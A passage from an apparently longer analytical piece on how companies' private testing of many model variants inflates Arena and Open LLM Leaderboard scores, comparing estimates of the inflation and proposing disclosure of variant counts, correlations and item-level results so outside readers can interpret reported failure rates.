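Outsiders often don't know that a selection took place. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, rates models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. Its rules let a company test several variants and publish a score only for the one it released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4.

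As an experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of the simulation, but about 50 points from twenty in their main text. Arena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and puts the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) projects about 10 points for 27 variants at a similar number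 of votes. Both estimates imply a standard error of about 5 points per rating, so luck probably adds closer to 10 points than 100 to a well-tested model's score. Real differences between variants would raise the best score further, but this extra gain would not be inflation.

Messing's projection rises to 41 points if a single language model with one prompt does the judging, because more votes from the same judge do not average out its peculiarities.

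Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per company. Arena has relied on fresh votes instead. If more than ten models had been in private testing at once, LMArena's May *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) marked a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records a broader rule from September that marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. The policy that Arena (2026) published in April keeps this rule and still lets companies test several variants and learn the results privately.

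Fresh votes work well as a remedy if there are enough of them. But if Arena pools them with the earlier votes, as a two-stage trial pools its data, a model with 3,000 votes before release and 2,000 after would keep 60% of its inflation.

### What an outside reader needs

Even without other details, knowing how many variants a company tested helps in interpreting its reported failure rate. If the company tested only one variant and it failed on 5 of 200 requests, the true failure rate is at most 5.2%, with 95% confidence. If that variant was the best of ten, the limit is 6.9%.

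When a company doesn't disclose how many variants it tried, a reader can estimate how many there could have been before the result stopped being significant. Yang and Chen (2026) did this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on fixed benchmarks, in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* In the leaderboard's first version, the top model led by 2.61 standard errors, well above the 1.64 needed if the company tried only one model. If the company had picked the best of 27 variants, a correction that makes no assumption about their correlation would require 2.9. By Yang and Chen's simplest calculation, the lead stays significant with as many as 13 to 17 hidden variants, depending on how closely their scores are correlated. Of the 394 gaps they examined between neighboring models, 391 were too small to be significant even if there was no hidden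 selection.

Variants of one model tend to fail on the same items, so choosing the best of 27 variants inflates its score only as much as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones would, under the correlations that Yang and Chen consider. Estimating the correlation requires item-level results, and a single summary figure can be misleading. In one family of five fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.90 across all test items pooled, but 0.46 for the score that weights two tests equally. The smaller test produced 91% of the noise in that score with 9% of the items.

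Empirical Bayes also requires the scores of the variants that were not selected. Pilots A and B had the same winning count, number of variants and average, but the winner's estimated failure rate was 3.7% in one and 5.0% in the other. A reader who knew only the winner's count and the number of variants could not tell which estimate was right. The list should include variants that failed the gate, with their capability scores, so that readers can see how many came close to the limit.

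Yang and Chen also want a record showing that the company fixed its list of candidates before it saw any benchmark results, because their calculation does not cover variants that a company designed in response to earlier scores. A declared count cannot show whether the company designed any variants that way.

A developer running a pilot like ReSI's already has most of this information. For ten pilots and 128 requests, it would fit in a table of ten columns and 128 rows showing which variant failed on which request. The developer can number the requests instead of printing them, so publishing the table need not reveal harmful text.
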